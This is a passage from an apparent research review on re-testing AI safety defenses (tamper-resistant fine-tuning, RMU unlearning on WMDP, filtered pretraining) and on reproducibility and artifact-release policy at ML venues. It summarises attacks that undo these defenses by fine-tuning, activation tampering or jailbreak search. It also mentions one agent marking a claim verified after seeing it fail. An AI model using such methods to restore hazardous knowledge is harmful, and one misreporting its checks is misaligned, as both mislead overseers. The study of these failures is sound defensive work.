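| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine on Llama 2, the attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model. With VAA on Qwen3, the attack destroyed much of the model's capability. Random guessing would score about 0.25 on four-option questions. VAA withstood the attack on Zephyr, but the defended model had already scored well below the undefended Zephyr's 0.664 beforehand.

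The curves do not fully fit the paper's emphasis on training for longer. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch as in the undefended model. Many of these defenses therefore seem to have delayed the rise very little, and they failed before the later passes. The curves can't show how little training an attacker would need, because the learning rate was still building up during the early measurements.

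### What the authors of a rebuilt defense can still dispute

Zloczower and colleagues built all 24 defended models themselves. They used the original teams' released code where they could, modified to run on all four base models. They acknowledge that their results concern these particular versions. This leaves the original teams several replies that the TAR team did not have.

- *The rebuild is not our defense.* SAM-unlearning is the clearest case. Its authors designed it to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to make models refuse harmful requests. A failure at the second task says little about the first.
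- *The training went badly.* For representation noising, the original ablations show that the number of training examples has a major effect on the strength of the defense, and that extra passes through the data seem to weaken it. Other defenses may be just as sensitive. Zloczower and colleagues tuned the settings of four of the six, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the last checkpoint saved before training stopped.
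- *The seed was unlucky.* They trained each defense with one seed and ran each attack with one seed. With representation noising, a change of seed was enough to turn a defense that held into one that failed.
- *The attack was outside our threat model.* Vaccine, for example, is meant to protect a model when users' fine-tuning data contains harmful examples, and its authors could say that they never claimed it would withstand thousands of steps on nothing else.

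If the checkers had used the authors' checkpoints, the authors could have given only the last of the four replies. Readers can judge that reply just by reading the original claim, whereas the other three require more experiments. Repeating the study with five defense seeds would take 120 defended models instead of 24, and the authors could still say that their own model was better.

These objections weaken individual results more than the overall pattern. One bad seed could explain why a particular defense failed on Qwen3, just as a lucky one could explain why VAA held up on Zephyr. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for why defenses of several different designs performed almost the same as the undefended Llama 3.1. The rebuilt versions may even be the more relevant test for a developer who wants to download the code and protect a new model, since that developer would also have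 to rebuild the defense. But a rebuilt model can only cast doubt on claims about the model in the original paper.

Zloczower and colleagues release their code but neither the defended models nor the attacked ones. If the VAA team wants to know why its defense held on Zephyr but damaged Qwen3, it has to rebuild the defended models again, with the same uncertainty about seeds and settings. Withholding the attacked models is understandable because they fulfil harmful requests. That reason applies much less to the defended models, since the undefended originals are already public. Che and colleagues, by contrast, released the unlearned models from their comparison.

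## Unlearning of hazardous knowledge: released models and withheld data

Che and colleagues measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that the TAR paper also used. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced these questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with RMU, an unlearning method that later papers often use as a baseline. They published most of their work but withheld a small part because they considered it dangerous. The published material was enough for other groups to show that RMU leaves much of the knowledge in the model.

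### A test that stands in for dangerous knowledge

Publishing questions on how to build a biological weapon would help people build one, so the question writers asked about closely related knowledge instead, such as facts an attacker would have to learn first or one component of a larger plan. The question set cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

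Li, Pan and colleagues are cautious about high scores, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into a weapon. They put more weight on low scores, which they take as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge. This inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, since nothing in its training rewards wrong answers, but it is much less reliable for a model whose developers have trained it to do badly on the subject.

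### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU trains the model so that the activations at one chosen layer become useless when the text is hazardous and stay as they were when it is harmless. The quantity it minimizes has two terms:

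L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖A_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖A_new(t) − A_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of harmless text

A_new(t) is the list of activations for token t in the model being trained, and A_old(t) is the corresponding list in the original model. The vector u is a random direction that the developers draw once and keep fixed. The number c sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and α sets how much weight the harmless text gets. The first term pulls the activations for every token in the hazardous text toward the same meaningless point. It also makes them unusually large, so the later layers have trouble processing them.

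The hazardous text consisted of the biology papers behind the questions and of documents about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. The developers did not train on the questions themselves, so a lower score means that RMU affected a whole subject and not just a list of known questions. They tried it on three open models:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
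|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Random guessing gives 25%. None of the three rival methods got Zephyr below 43.8% on biology, and all of them reduced its general knowledge more than RMU did. However, the MMLU averages don't show that RMU greatly reduced scores on two subjects, virology and computer security, which people also need for defensive work.

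### The first doubts about RMU

RMU changes the weights in only three of Zephyr's 32 layers. Li, Pan and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

In one of two checks, they trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to pick out the right answers from the model's activations, then tested it on the other half. It did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and they concluded that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But RMU has scrambled the activations the classifier reads, so the classifier's failure is weak evidence about what the untouched weights still contain.

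The other check was an automated search for prompts that would jailbreak Yi 34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are a very small sample, and the search was a standard one, not adapted to RMU.

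The threat model excluded fine-tuning after unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues mainly considered hosted models, which a company can unlearn as the last step before putting them online. For open models, they claimed only that unlearning would stop attackers from using the model as released, and left relearning to future work. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning counts against the broader statement in the paper's introduction that unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge even when jailbroken, but it doesn't refute the claim about hosted models.

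### What the team released and what it kept

| Material | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3,668 questions | Public | Lets anyone measure hazardous knowledge and compare unlearning methods |
| 122 further biology questions | Private | Experts judged that they contained sensitive information |
| Code and unlearned models | Public | Lets others build on the work |
| Harmless biology and cybersecurity texts that RMU did not use | Public | May help later methods forget more precisely |
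| A model without the chemistry knowledge | Never made | The benefit might not justify the loss of general ability |

To decide what to withhold, the team first removed any question that experts considered sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two additional experts then looked at every question, and lawyers checked the set against United States export controls. These checks all took place within the project. ICML, which published the paper in 2024, asked authors at the time only to state why they could not release something.

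Zephyr scored about the same on the 122 private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public set is a fair substitute for more dangerous material. Outsiders cannot repeat this comparison. It is also imprecise, because the margin of error near chance is about 7.7 points with so few questions.

Everything else was open to checking. The paper's table shows RMU reducing conversational ability by 0.23 points for Zephyr and 0.06 for Yi on a ten-point scale, but its text gives 0.13 and 0.54. Anyone with the models can rerun the test. The project's notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, record that the team corrected formatting errors in April 2024 and removed some of the cybersecurity questions, so a score means little unless the version of the question set is known.

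The original Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral models were already public with all their knowledge intact, so releasing the unlearned versions added hardly any danger. The team could therefore let others attack the defense while withholding the most sensitive questions.

### What outsiders found

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of models edited with RMU by fine-tuning them on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. They got a similar result without training by removing certain directions from the models' activations.

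Both results are unusually clear evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights, because a model cannot learn virology from ten unrelated examples or from having part of its activations deleted.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports a re-test of RMU without access to the weights. The researchers applied RMU to Llama 3 8B, published the resulting model, and asked people to extract hazardous biology knowledge from it in multi-turn conversations. They recovered some of it, so questioning a model can also reveal that knowledge remains. Because this was a rebuilt model, the result applies to RMU as a method and not to the three models in the original paper.

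### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues compared prompts and weight access directly. They tested their 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, eight for each method, and the TAR team's own second checkpoint. They ran eleven attacks on these models, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which tampered with the activations or the weights. These are the biology scores for the best checkpoint of each method:

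| Method | Ordinary questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting (the method behind circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
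| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

On average, the eight unlearned models scored 28% on ordinary questions, 32% under the best prompt attack and 61% under the best tampering attack. Someone who could only send prompts, even using all five prompt attacks, would have concluded that most of these methods worked, although fine-tuning could undo them within 16 steps.

The last column measures how well each method forgets the subject without damaging the model, leaving attacks aside. For representation rerouting, the biology score fell by 44 points, from 70% to 26%. A weighted average of three general tests fell by 1 point. Perfect forgetting would have been a fall of 45 points, from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing, so the score is

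(44 − 1) / 45 = 0.96.

Representation rerouting and ELM are nearly perfect by this measure, yet tampering brought their models back to 66% and 71%. TAR resisted tampering best but scored lowest, because it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text. A conference that judged unlearning papers only by forgetting and general ability would have preferred the methods that tampering undid almost completely.

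For the same reason, a lower score than RMU's on the ordinary questions doesn't by itself show that a new method removed more of the knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports such scores for Phi-1.5 and Zephyr 7B.

The number of attacks in a paper can also be misleading. Three underlying patterns explain 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked on different models, and the most important one separates fine-tuning on biology text from the other attacks. Adding a sixth and seventh prompt attack may therefore reveal little that the first five did not.

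Access to the weights also helps testers judge models that the public can only query. In this comparison, models that were easier to tamper with also tended to be easier to attack with prompts, and fine-tuning generally recovered more than prompts did. A tester with the weights can therefore get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract.

All except one of these models are rebuilds, but developers who doubt a rebuilt version of their method can load it and check it for errors.

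### Models that never had the knowledge

Deeb and Roger's control was a model that was never trained on the invented facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues made comparable models for hazardous biology by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

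Unlearning was undone within 16 steps. The two studies used different base models and attack settings, so their results don't give an exact ratio. But one would expect a gap this large if unlearning mostly hides knowledge while filtering mostly prevents models from learning it. Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt.

The team released the suite of models, including an unfiltered one for comparison. These checkpoints matter even more than those for RMU, because few outside groups could afford to pretrain several models of this size just to check a safety claim. Without the released weights, there would be almost no re-tests. A filtered model is also among the safest things to release, provided the safety claim about it is true.

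### Gradient sealing and a mild attack

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a defense against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning sends a correction signal backward through many small gates in the network. When the input to a gate is strongly negative, the gate lets almost none of the signal through.

The developers first fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on hazardous text to find which gates such training relies on. They then train the original model to keep the inputs to those gates strongly negative on hazardous text. At the same time, they suppress hazardous answers and preserve ordinary ones.

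Their definition of success is strict: no attack in a stated class may bring the hazardous score above a limit while the model remains useful. For WMDP, however, they report one kind of attack, full fine-tuning for 150 steps at a single learning rate. These are Zephyr's scores after 125 of those steps:

| Defense | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
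| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing performs best, but the RMU row is a reason to doubt the comparison. Che and colleagues brought RMU back to 57%, and it averaged 64.9% on biology in the TAR team's attacks. Under this attack it reached only 34.8%, not far above the 31.2% that its developers reported without any attack. The other tests used Llama 3 8B instead of Zephyr, which may explain part of the difference, but more likely this attack was too mild to distinguish a strong defense from a weak one.

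The paper's measurements suggest that the seal is partial. In a test with invented facts on a 2-billion-parameter model, the selected gates let through about 23% less of the signal than before. After ten rounds of attack, the reduction fell to about 6%. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this partial reversal and do not claim that the forgetting is permanent.

They announce no release of code or models in their main text. Anyone who wants to try a higher learning rate has to rebuild the defense first, and it isn't entirely clear which version to rebuild. In a note on the additional analyses, the appendix refers to "metric-specific candidate selections" in the main table, which could mean that different numbers for the same defense come from differently configured models. A released checkpoint would settle that question, and as with RMU, danger would be a poor reason to withhold it.

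### Sealed tests and published hashes

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, show in a controlled setting how misleading it can be to test unlearning with questions alone. They taught small language models a few invented facts and then tried to make the models forget them. Because the facts were invented, they could also train a reference model in the same way but without those facts, which cannot be done cheaply for real biology. They repeated this for 45 combinations of model and random seed.

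One common way to test unlearning is to ask a model the questions developers used in training and check whether its answers match the reference model's. Many models that passed this test still showed knowledge of the facts when the questions were reworded. The gap averaged 2.82 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer about 17 times as much probability as a model that had never learned it (e^2.82 ≈ 17).

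Yang and Yeung then built a better test from new wordings. In all 45 cases, it rejected the model that still had the facts, and it accepted the reference model in 44. They also tried to fool their whole set of question-based checks by leaving the knowledge in place and lowering the probability of the correct answers by a fixed amount. This fake passed every check in 12 of the 45 cases. They write that catching it would require retraining the model or looking inside it, which a tester who can only ask questions cannot do.

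For the tests on these fakes and reference models, they used a set of wordings that they had kept sealed and used only once. To prove that they had not changed it after seeing the results, they propose publishing its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. If even one character of the file changes, the string comes out completely different, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. The authors would proceed as follows:

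1. They write the test, calculate its hash and publish the hash with a reliable date.
2. They run the test.
3. They release the test after all decisions have been made, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

The July 2026 version of the paper still lacks the hash. Yang and Yeung promise to add it in a revision, along with a link to the code. By then the results will have been public for some time, so the hash can prove only that they haven't changed the test since the revision, not that they fixed it before getting the results.

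Even a timely hash doesn't show that the questions were good, that the authors ran the test only once, or that they reported the score correctly. If the test is short enough to guess, an outsider could uncover it by hashing likely versions until one matches, so the authors should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

Hazardous questions would need a different third step, because their authors could never publish them. The authors could instead give the file to a trusted checker, who would compare the hash and run the test. If Li, Pan and colleagues had published a hash of their 122 private questions in 2024, a checker could now confirm that the set was the original and test the released RMU models with it.

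## Checking results after submission

Specialists found most of the failures described above by picking a defense and attacking it. In 2026, a small conference and a company had AI agents check papers in bulk, and NeurIPS created a separate track for replication studies done by people.

### An agent audit with the authors' help

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) designed a system in which an AI agent checked the code of the 36 papers accepted by STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference, before the conference published them. They describe it in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. The organizers kept a paper out of the proceedings until its authors had resolved every issue, which gave the organizers more leverage than a conference has if it accepts "no" on a checklist.

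Their checklist is also much more specific than the NeurIPS one. Authors fill in a row for every experimental table and figure in the main text. In each row, they give the script and exact command that produce the result, the expected output and running time, and how far a rerun may differ from the printed numbers. They also state whether the submitted material reproduces the result fully, partly or not at all, and explain any gap.

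In the first stage, the main agent gives each result to a checker agent, which has 30 minutes to find the code, compare it with the paper and run what it can. A verifier agent then reviews the checker's findings and decides whether the authors need to do anything. For example, it requests nothing if a demonstration covers only one city and the authors said so, but it requests the core code if that is missing for an experiment that would take five hours. Human reviewers approve each request before the authors see it. In the second stage, the authors explain or revise their code, the agents check the response, and the reviewers decide whether to close the issue.

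The agents examined 133 results (74 figures and 59 tables). They produced new output for 48 (36%), but three of those outputs were incomplete or did not match the paper. The agents fully reproduced at most 45 results in the first stage, and probably fewer, because some successful runs used a reduced version of the experiment. For 68 results in 27 papers, a full check would have taken more time or resources than the agents had.

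The reviewers sent out 20 issues about ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single submission. All ten teams improved their code, which is a good result given that the check mostly could not be completed. The reviewers eventually closed every issue, but in six cases the agent had confirmed only that the missing code had been added.

The agents made mistakes and were inconsistent. In one paper, they reported that a calculation was missing when it was in another file, and a reviewer withdrew the finding. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on the 39 results in the ten papers with issues, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 results for the authors to act on. With blank checklists, the numbers rose to 28, 29 and 27.

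The completed checklists spared authors many requests about limits they had already declared, but they could also hide a problem. One paper's checklist called for the agent to assemble a table from saved results, and all three audits that used the checklist did only that. One of the audits without it traced the numbers further back and found that the data-generation code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

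The audit was quick. The agents spent a total of 6.34 hours running commands in the first stage. In the repeat audits with completed checklists, the median paper took 40 minutes. The repeat audits averaged 25 million tokens per paper, counting everything the agents read and wrote.

### What the audit would find in a defense paper

Researchers who propose a defense would list their own attacks in the checklist, so an agent that followed it would only reproduce their results.

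An agent that also reads the code could do better, since some defenses looked strong only because of a programming mistake. The last two columns of the following table are judgments based on the known causes, not test results.

| Defense | What the re-testers changed or found | Would rerunning the code reveal it? | Would reading the code reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | One line gave the attack a poor substitute for the gradient | No, the rerun would repeat the mistake | Quite possibly |
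| Representation noising | Shuffling the attacker's examples weakened the defense | No, the original order gave the published result | Possibly, since the code fixed the order |
| TAR | A software library replaced the chosen seeds | Probably not | Unlikely, since the cause was outside the authors' code |
| Circuit breakers | Better tuning made the embedding attack succeed | No | Unlikely, since a badly tuned attack is not a bug |

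There is evidence that agents are good at this kind of reading. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code. It found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code and differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial. The review measured how often the agent raised false alarms, but not how many problems it missed.

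The agent found the code behind every traced result for only 8% of the papers. A defense paper with the same gaps could include code for training the defense but not for the attacks. A checker would then have to guess the settings, as happened with the speech defense in the 2020 re-test.

### The ICML papers and the coding agents

Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a much larger check from July 15 to August 2. Anyone with a coding agent could pick a paper from ICML 2026, try to reproduce its claims one by one, and publish a logbook with the commands, outputs and conclusions. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. The prizes totaled $4,000 in computing credits, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result.

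Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required agents to attempt an independent reproduction even when the code, the data or a checkpoint was missing. Agents had to use the real experimental setup unless it was unavailable or infeasible, in which case they could use a small substitute labeled "toy". A full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, and a toy reproduction earned one.

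Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face reported the results in August in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The totals here come from a summary of it by Plushcap, a website that tracks company blogs. The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because artifacts were missing or the tests were too small.

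These verdicts are about what the agents did and are less reliable as verdicts on the papers. Replying to a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, another user counted the results again from the public files. A single language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. For 405 claims in 240 papers, it had accepted both one agent's verification and another agent's falsification. Abid's count of papers with conflicting results was nearly the same, at 242.

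One of these disagreements closely resembles the problem with defense claims. A mathematical result in one paper was supposed to hold for a setting α up to and including 2/3. One agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, noticed a failure at 0.66, attributed it to slow convergence and reported the claim as verified. ProCreations' agent tested the limit of 2/3 at 60 widths and found that the claim failed there. Both logbooks earned full points. Rerunning a defense's own attacks is like testing α between 0.1 and 0.5.

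Participants also had little reason to spend long on any one paper. The two leaders had 363 and 352 counted logbooks after 19 days, about 19 papers a day each. A falsification earned the same as a verification, even if it took ten times as long to find. The prize for the best negative result rewarded longer searches, but it had only one winner.

The logbooks varied widely in quality. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper about running language models on long texts by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten math problems through an API, and expected two points for toy reproductions. Someone who used this method to check a tamper-resistance claim would never test the defended model.

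At the other extreme, a participant could refute a claim without running a model. *Falsification logbook* recalculates six claims of a paper from the paper's own tables and marks all six as false. A reported drop of 45%, for example, came out as 35%. Such a check would catch an inconsistency like the one between the text and the table in the WMDP paper, but it would not test whether a defense works.

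The challenge did find deeper faults. The summary of Abid's post mentions a flawed robustness theorem and an evaluation that padding tokens had distorted. So a defense that rests on a theorem can fail this kind of check even if no one has its weights. But some of the claimed falsifications were wrong. According to Dong and colleagues, the organizers withdrew one after finding that the agent had compared running times in different units.

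So the challenge could have exposed a failed defense, provided a participant chose the paper and tried attacks the paper had not. How conclusive the result would have been depends on which model the participant tested. Hugging Face let participants replace a paper's model with a similar open one and still receive full points, if the model was not the research contribution. A defense's authors can say that their contribution is the method, and an agent may then apply that method to a different model and break the defense there. As with the six defenses that Zloczower and colleagues rebuilt, the authors could then blame the failure on the rebuild.

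### Reproducibility papers at NeurIPS

Human replicators can spend months on a paper that an agent checks in an hour. They have had a venue since 2018, when ICLR hosted the first reproducibility challenge. Its successor, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, is an official NeurIPS track for the first time in 2026.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) accept a study between June 20, 2025 and September 30, 2026, and certify it as a reproducibility study. A committee then checks only whether the study fits the track. Accepted studies get a presentation at the conference in Sydney but do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS strongly recommends, but does not require, that replicators share their code and archive it permanently.

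The track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce, as well as work on whether a claim holds beyond the original paper. A re-test with a stronger attack would fit best in the last category. The call invites "stress-testing" only for evaluation benchmarks and doesn't mention defenses or attacks. A replicator who takes "reproducibility" literally could publish a confirmation of a defense that a stronger attack has already broken.

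The track also accepts only studies of papers published since 2025. That includes TAR, which appeared at ICLR 2025, but excludes circuit breakers, representation noising and RMU. Replicators have no right to the original authors' checkpoint, so if those authors withhold the model, replicators can offer at most a rebuilt version.

Another proposal is closer to what re-testers do. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues for a venue for showing that published papers are wrong. Other researchers publicly contested one of its examples, an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper on protecting privacy with condensed datasets. Breaking a defense would count as a contribution in itself on such a track, which would give academics more reason to do it.

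### Badges after publication

A reader who finds a defense paper may never come across the study that refutes it. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca propose a fix in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), which is to attach the outcome of each check to the paper itself. They first proposed this in January 2026.

Any research group could choose a published paper, check its results and send a report to the journal or proceedings. The report would list the claims checked, give the hardware, settings and seeds, and compare the results with the original numbers. If reviewers approved the report, the paper would get one of two ACM badges, "Results Reproduced" or "Results Replicated", depending on whose code the group had used. A paper could have at most one of each badge, so that groups would spread their effort over more papers.

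The proposal also covers negative reports. Reviewers would assess the evidence, the authors could respond, and the journal would link a confirmed report to the paper and correct or retract the paper if necessary. This is the most useful part of the proposal for defenses, because anyone who looked up the circuit breakers paper would see the re-test.

But a negative report has to show that the paper's results cannot be reproduced or replicated, and the results of a broken defense often can be. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers for representation noising before they shuffled the data. Under the proposal, that first step could have earned the paper a badge. López-Moreno and colleagues do want verifiers to report a suspected flaw in an experiment instead of just matching its numbers, so a journal could interpret the rule broadly. It would be better for the rule to state that an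 attack within the stated budget counts as a negative result if it succeeds more often than the paper claims, even if every number in the paper is correct.

The authors concede that checking code would not have detected wrong values in a graph-learning benchmark that affected six years of research. They also cite a study in which only seven of 18 recommendation algorithms could be reproduced, and simple methods could beat six of those seven. A "Results Reproduced" badge would have been accurate for each of the six, but readers would have learned little from it about whether the algorithm was any good.

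Checkers are advised to pick another paper when artifacts are missing. López-Moreno and colleagues reasonably worry that repeated demands for restricted data can amount to harassment of individual authors. As a general rule, though, the advice would steer checkers toward defenses whose authors share their models. Readers would also be unable to tell whether a paper lacked a badge because nobody had tried to check it or because it couldn't be checked.

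All of this is still a proposal. Its authors suggest a pilot of five to ten papers over six months. They prefer human verifiers for now because people are accountable for their work, but would accept agents later, with a badge showing that an agent did the verification.

### What a search for a stronger attack requires

Several of the attacks that broke published defenses were fairly simple. Re-testers shuffled the training examples, reran an attack with new seeds, or put the questions in the chat format. An agent could work through a list of such variations without needing original ideas.

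In economics, agents already do something similar. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, gave a language model the published data and code for 4,452 articles. The model reran the calculations, tested how sensitive they were to changes, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, though a flag is not a confirmed error. It could vary the calculations only because the original authors had published their data and code.

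Machine learning agents are also getting better at replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter agent trained for this work outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. In the small experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, people reproduced results about twice as fast with an agent's help, and a fifth of the attempts without an agent ran out of time. Both studies tested whether a paper's results could be reproduced, so neither shows how well an agent would do at breaking a paper's defense.

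To search for a stronger attack on a tamper-resistant model, an agent or a human replicator would need:

- the defended checkpoint, or a host that allows any fine-tuning procedure on it, and the original model for comparison;
- the claim with its limits, so that it is clear which attacks count;
- the authors' attack code and test questions, and suitable data for fine-tuning;
- a goal of raising the harmful score as far as possible within the budget, instead of matching the published score;
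- enough computing time to try many settings and repeat each one.

For a model of ordinary research size, the computing is affordable. At 26 minutes per attack on representation noising, ten combinations of settings with five random orders each would take

10 × 5 × 26 minutes ≈ 22 hours,

or about 30 Canadian dollars at the prices in that paper. This is cheap, but it is more than three times as long as the STAI-X agents spent running commands for all 36 papers. Their limit of 30 minutes per result would have allowed one of the fifty runs.

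Without the checkpoint, the replicator would have to train several versions of the defense with different seeds. Five versions would cost about $14 to train and $150 to attack, more than five times the cost of attacking the published model alone. The results still could not refute the claim about the published model.

A list of variations may miss attacks that work. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, human attackers did better than an automated search. A badge or a "verified" label would encourage authors to present an agent's failure to break a defense as proof that the defense works. An agent's success is much easier to trust, because anyone with the same checkpoint can rerun the attack to check it. The inconsistency that Dong and colleagues found is less of a problem here than in an ordinary audit, because people can confirm one agent's successful attack even if four others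 find nothing.

The results also need to be stored safely. Hugging Face told participants to publish all their scripts, datasets and checkpoints. An agent that followed this instruction after restoring a model's knowledge of hazardous biology would have put the restored model online. STAI-X uses a private repository for each paper, open only to that paper's authors and the reviewers. This is a better arrangement unless the original model was already public.

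## Two venues that require artifacts and allow exceptions

Anyone who wants to attack a published defense needs the defended checkpoint, but the main tracks of NeurIPS and ICML let authors withhold it. Two other venues have stricter rules about artifacts. The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track requires authors to release new datasets and some kinds of code. Since 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, has required authors to share their artifacts or explain why they cannot. Both venues have had to decide which reasons for withholding artifacts are good enough, though neither wrote its rules with defended models in mind.

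### Data and code in the Evaluations and Datasets track

NeurIPS called this track Datasets and Benchmarks until 2026. When announcing the new name, NeurIPS (2026) explained that it now treats evaluation itself as an object of study, including auditing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The track shares its deadlines and proceedings with the main track, but data and code count as part of the submission rather than as a supplement. In 2026, authors therefore had to submit them in final form with the paper by May 6.

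Every reviewer has to be able to access a new dataset from that day without asking the researchers for it. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the authors have to make the dataset public by the deadline for the final version.

In its call for papers, NeurIPS requires code at submission if the main contribution is a reusable program "whose functionality must be inspected in order to evaluate the scientific claims". Its examples are benchmark suites, evaluation environments, data generators and software tools. Analytical, empirical, conceptual or methodological papers may leave the code out, provided they contain enough detail for a meaningful review.

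Authors who leave it out have to justify this in a separate field of the submission form. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers how to treat a missing program for each type of paper:

| Main contribution | Code | If the code is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tool or platform | Mandatory in most cases | Reject, unless the justification is convincing |
| Benchmark | Strongly encouraged | Judge whether the justification is convincing |
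| Evaluation method or metric | Encouraged | Judge whether the justification is convincing |
| Replication or stress test of an evaluation | Encouraged | Judge the justification carefully; others must be able to verify the claims |

The call requires code for a benchmark suite, while the guidelines only encourage it, so reviewers might differ in how they treat a benchmark without code.

Even so, the justification counts for much more here than in the main track, where "no because the code is proprietary" is a model answer. Reviewers have to decide whether they can assess the claims without the code, and if they can't, they may reject the paper. Their decision depends much more on what they need than on why the team wants to withhold the code. A detailed enough paper could pass even if the reason for secrecy is poor, and a good reason won't necessarily prevent rejection.

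A claim of tamper resistance would often fail such a test, because a reviewer can't fine-tune the model from a description, however detailed. But a defense paper normally belongs in the main track. NeurIPS illustrates the boundary with researchers who evaluate language models on legal work. If their main contribution is the evaluation, they may choose the Evaluations and Datasets track, but if they use the findings to build a model that reasons better about law, they may choose the main track. By the same logic, a new set of attacks on defended models would go to the stricter Evaluations and Datasets track, and a new defense would go to the more lenient main track.

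A re-test could also fit the stricter track, which welcomes rigorous "stress-testing of prior evaluations". The re-testers would then have to make their claims verifiable, a requirement that did not apply to the original defense paper.

### Penalties before and after review

NeurIPS chairs may desk-reject a paper, meaning they turn it down without a full review, if reviewers cannot access the data or code. Dataset submissions must also include a Croissant file, which describes the data in a standard format that software can read, and NeurIPS desk-rejected submissions that clearly failed to include one. Reviewers get an automated report on whether the links work and the description is complete, and they tell the area chair about any remaining problems.

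NeurIPS may also remove an accepted paper from the conference and proceedings if its authors don't make the dataset public in time, or if they change the dataset after the deadline in a way that invalidates the reviews. No comparable rule covers main-track authors who promise a checkpoint and never post it, though they could be investigated under the Code of Ethics.

### The exception for gated access

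Some data would harm people if anyone could download it. For such cases, NeurIPS (2026) allows gated access in its list of frequently asked questions for the track. The gate has to be necessary for the public good, for example because the dataset contains sensitive medical information. In addition, there must already be an established procedure for granting access that

- is open to a large section of the public,
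- gives people a rapid response and access to the data, and
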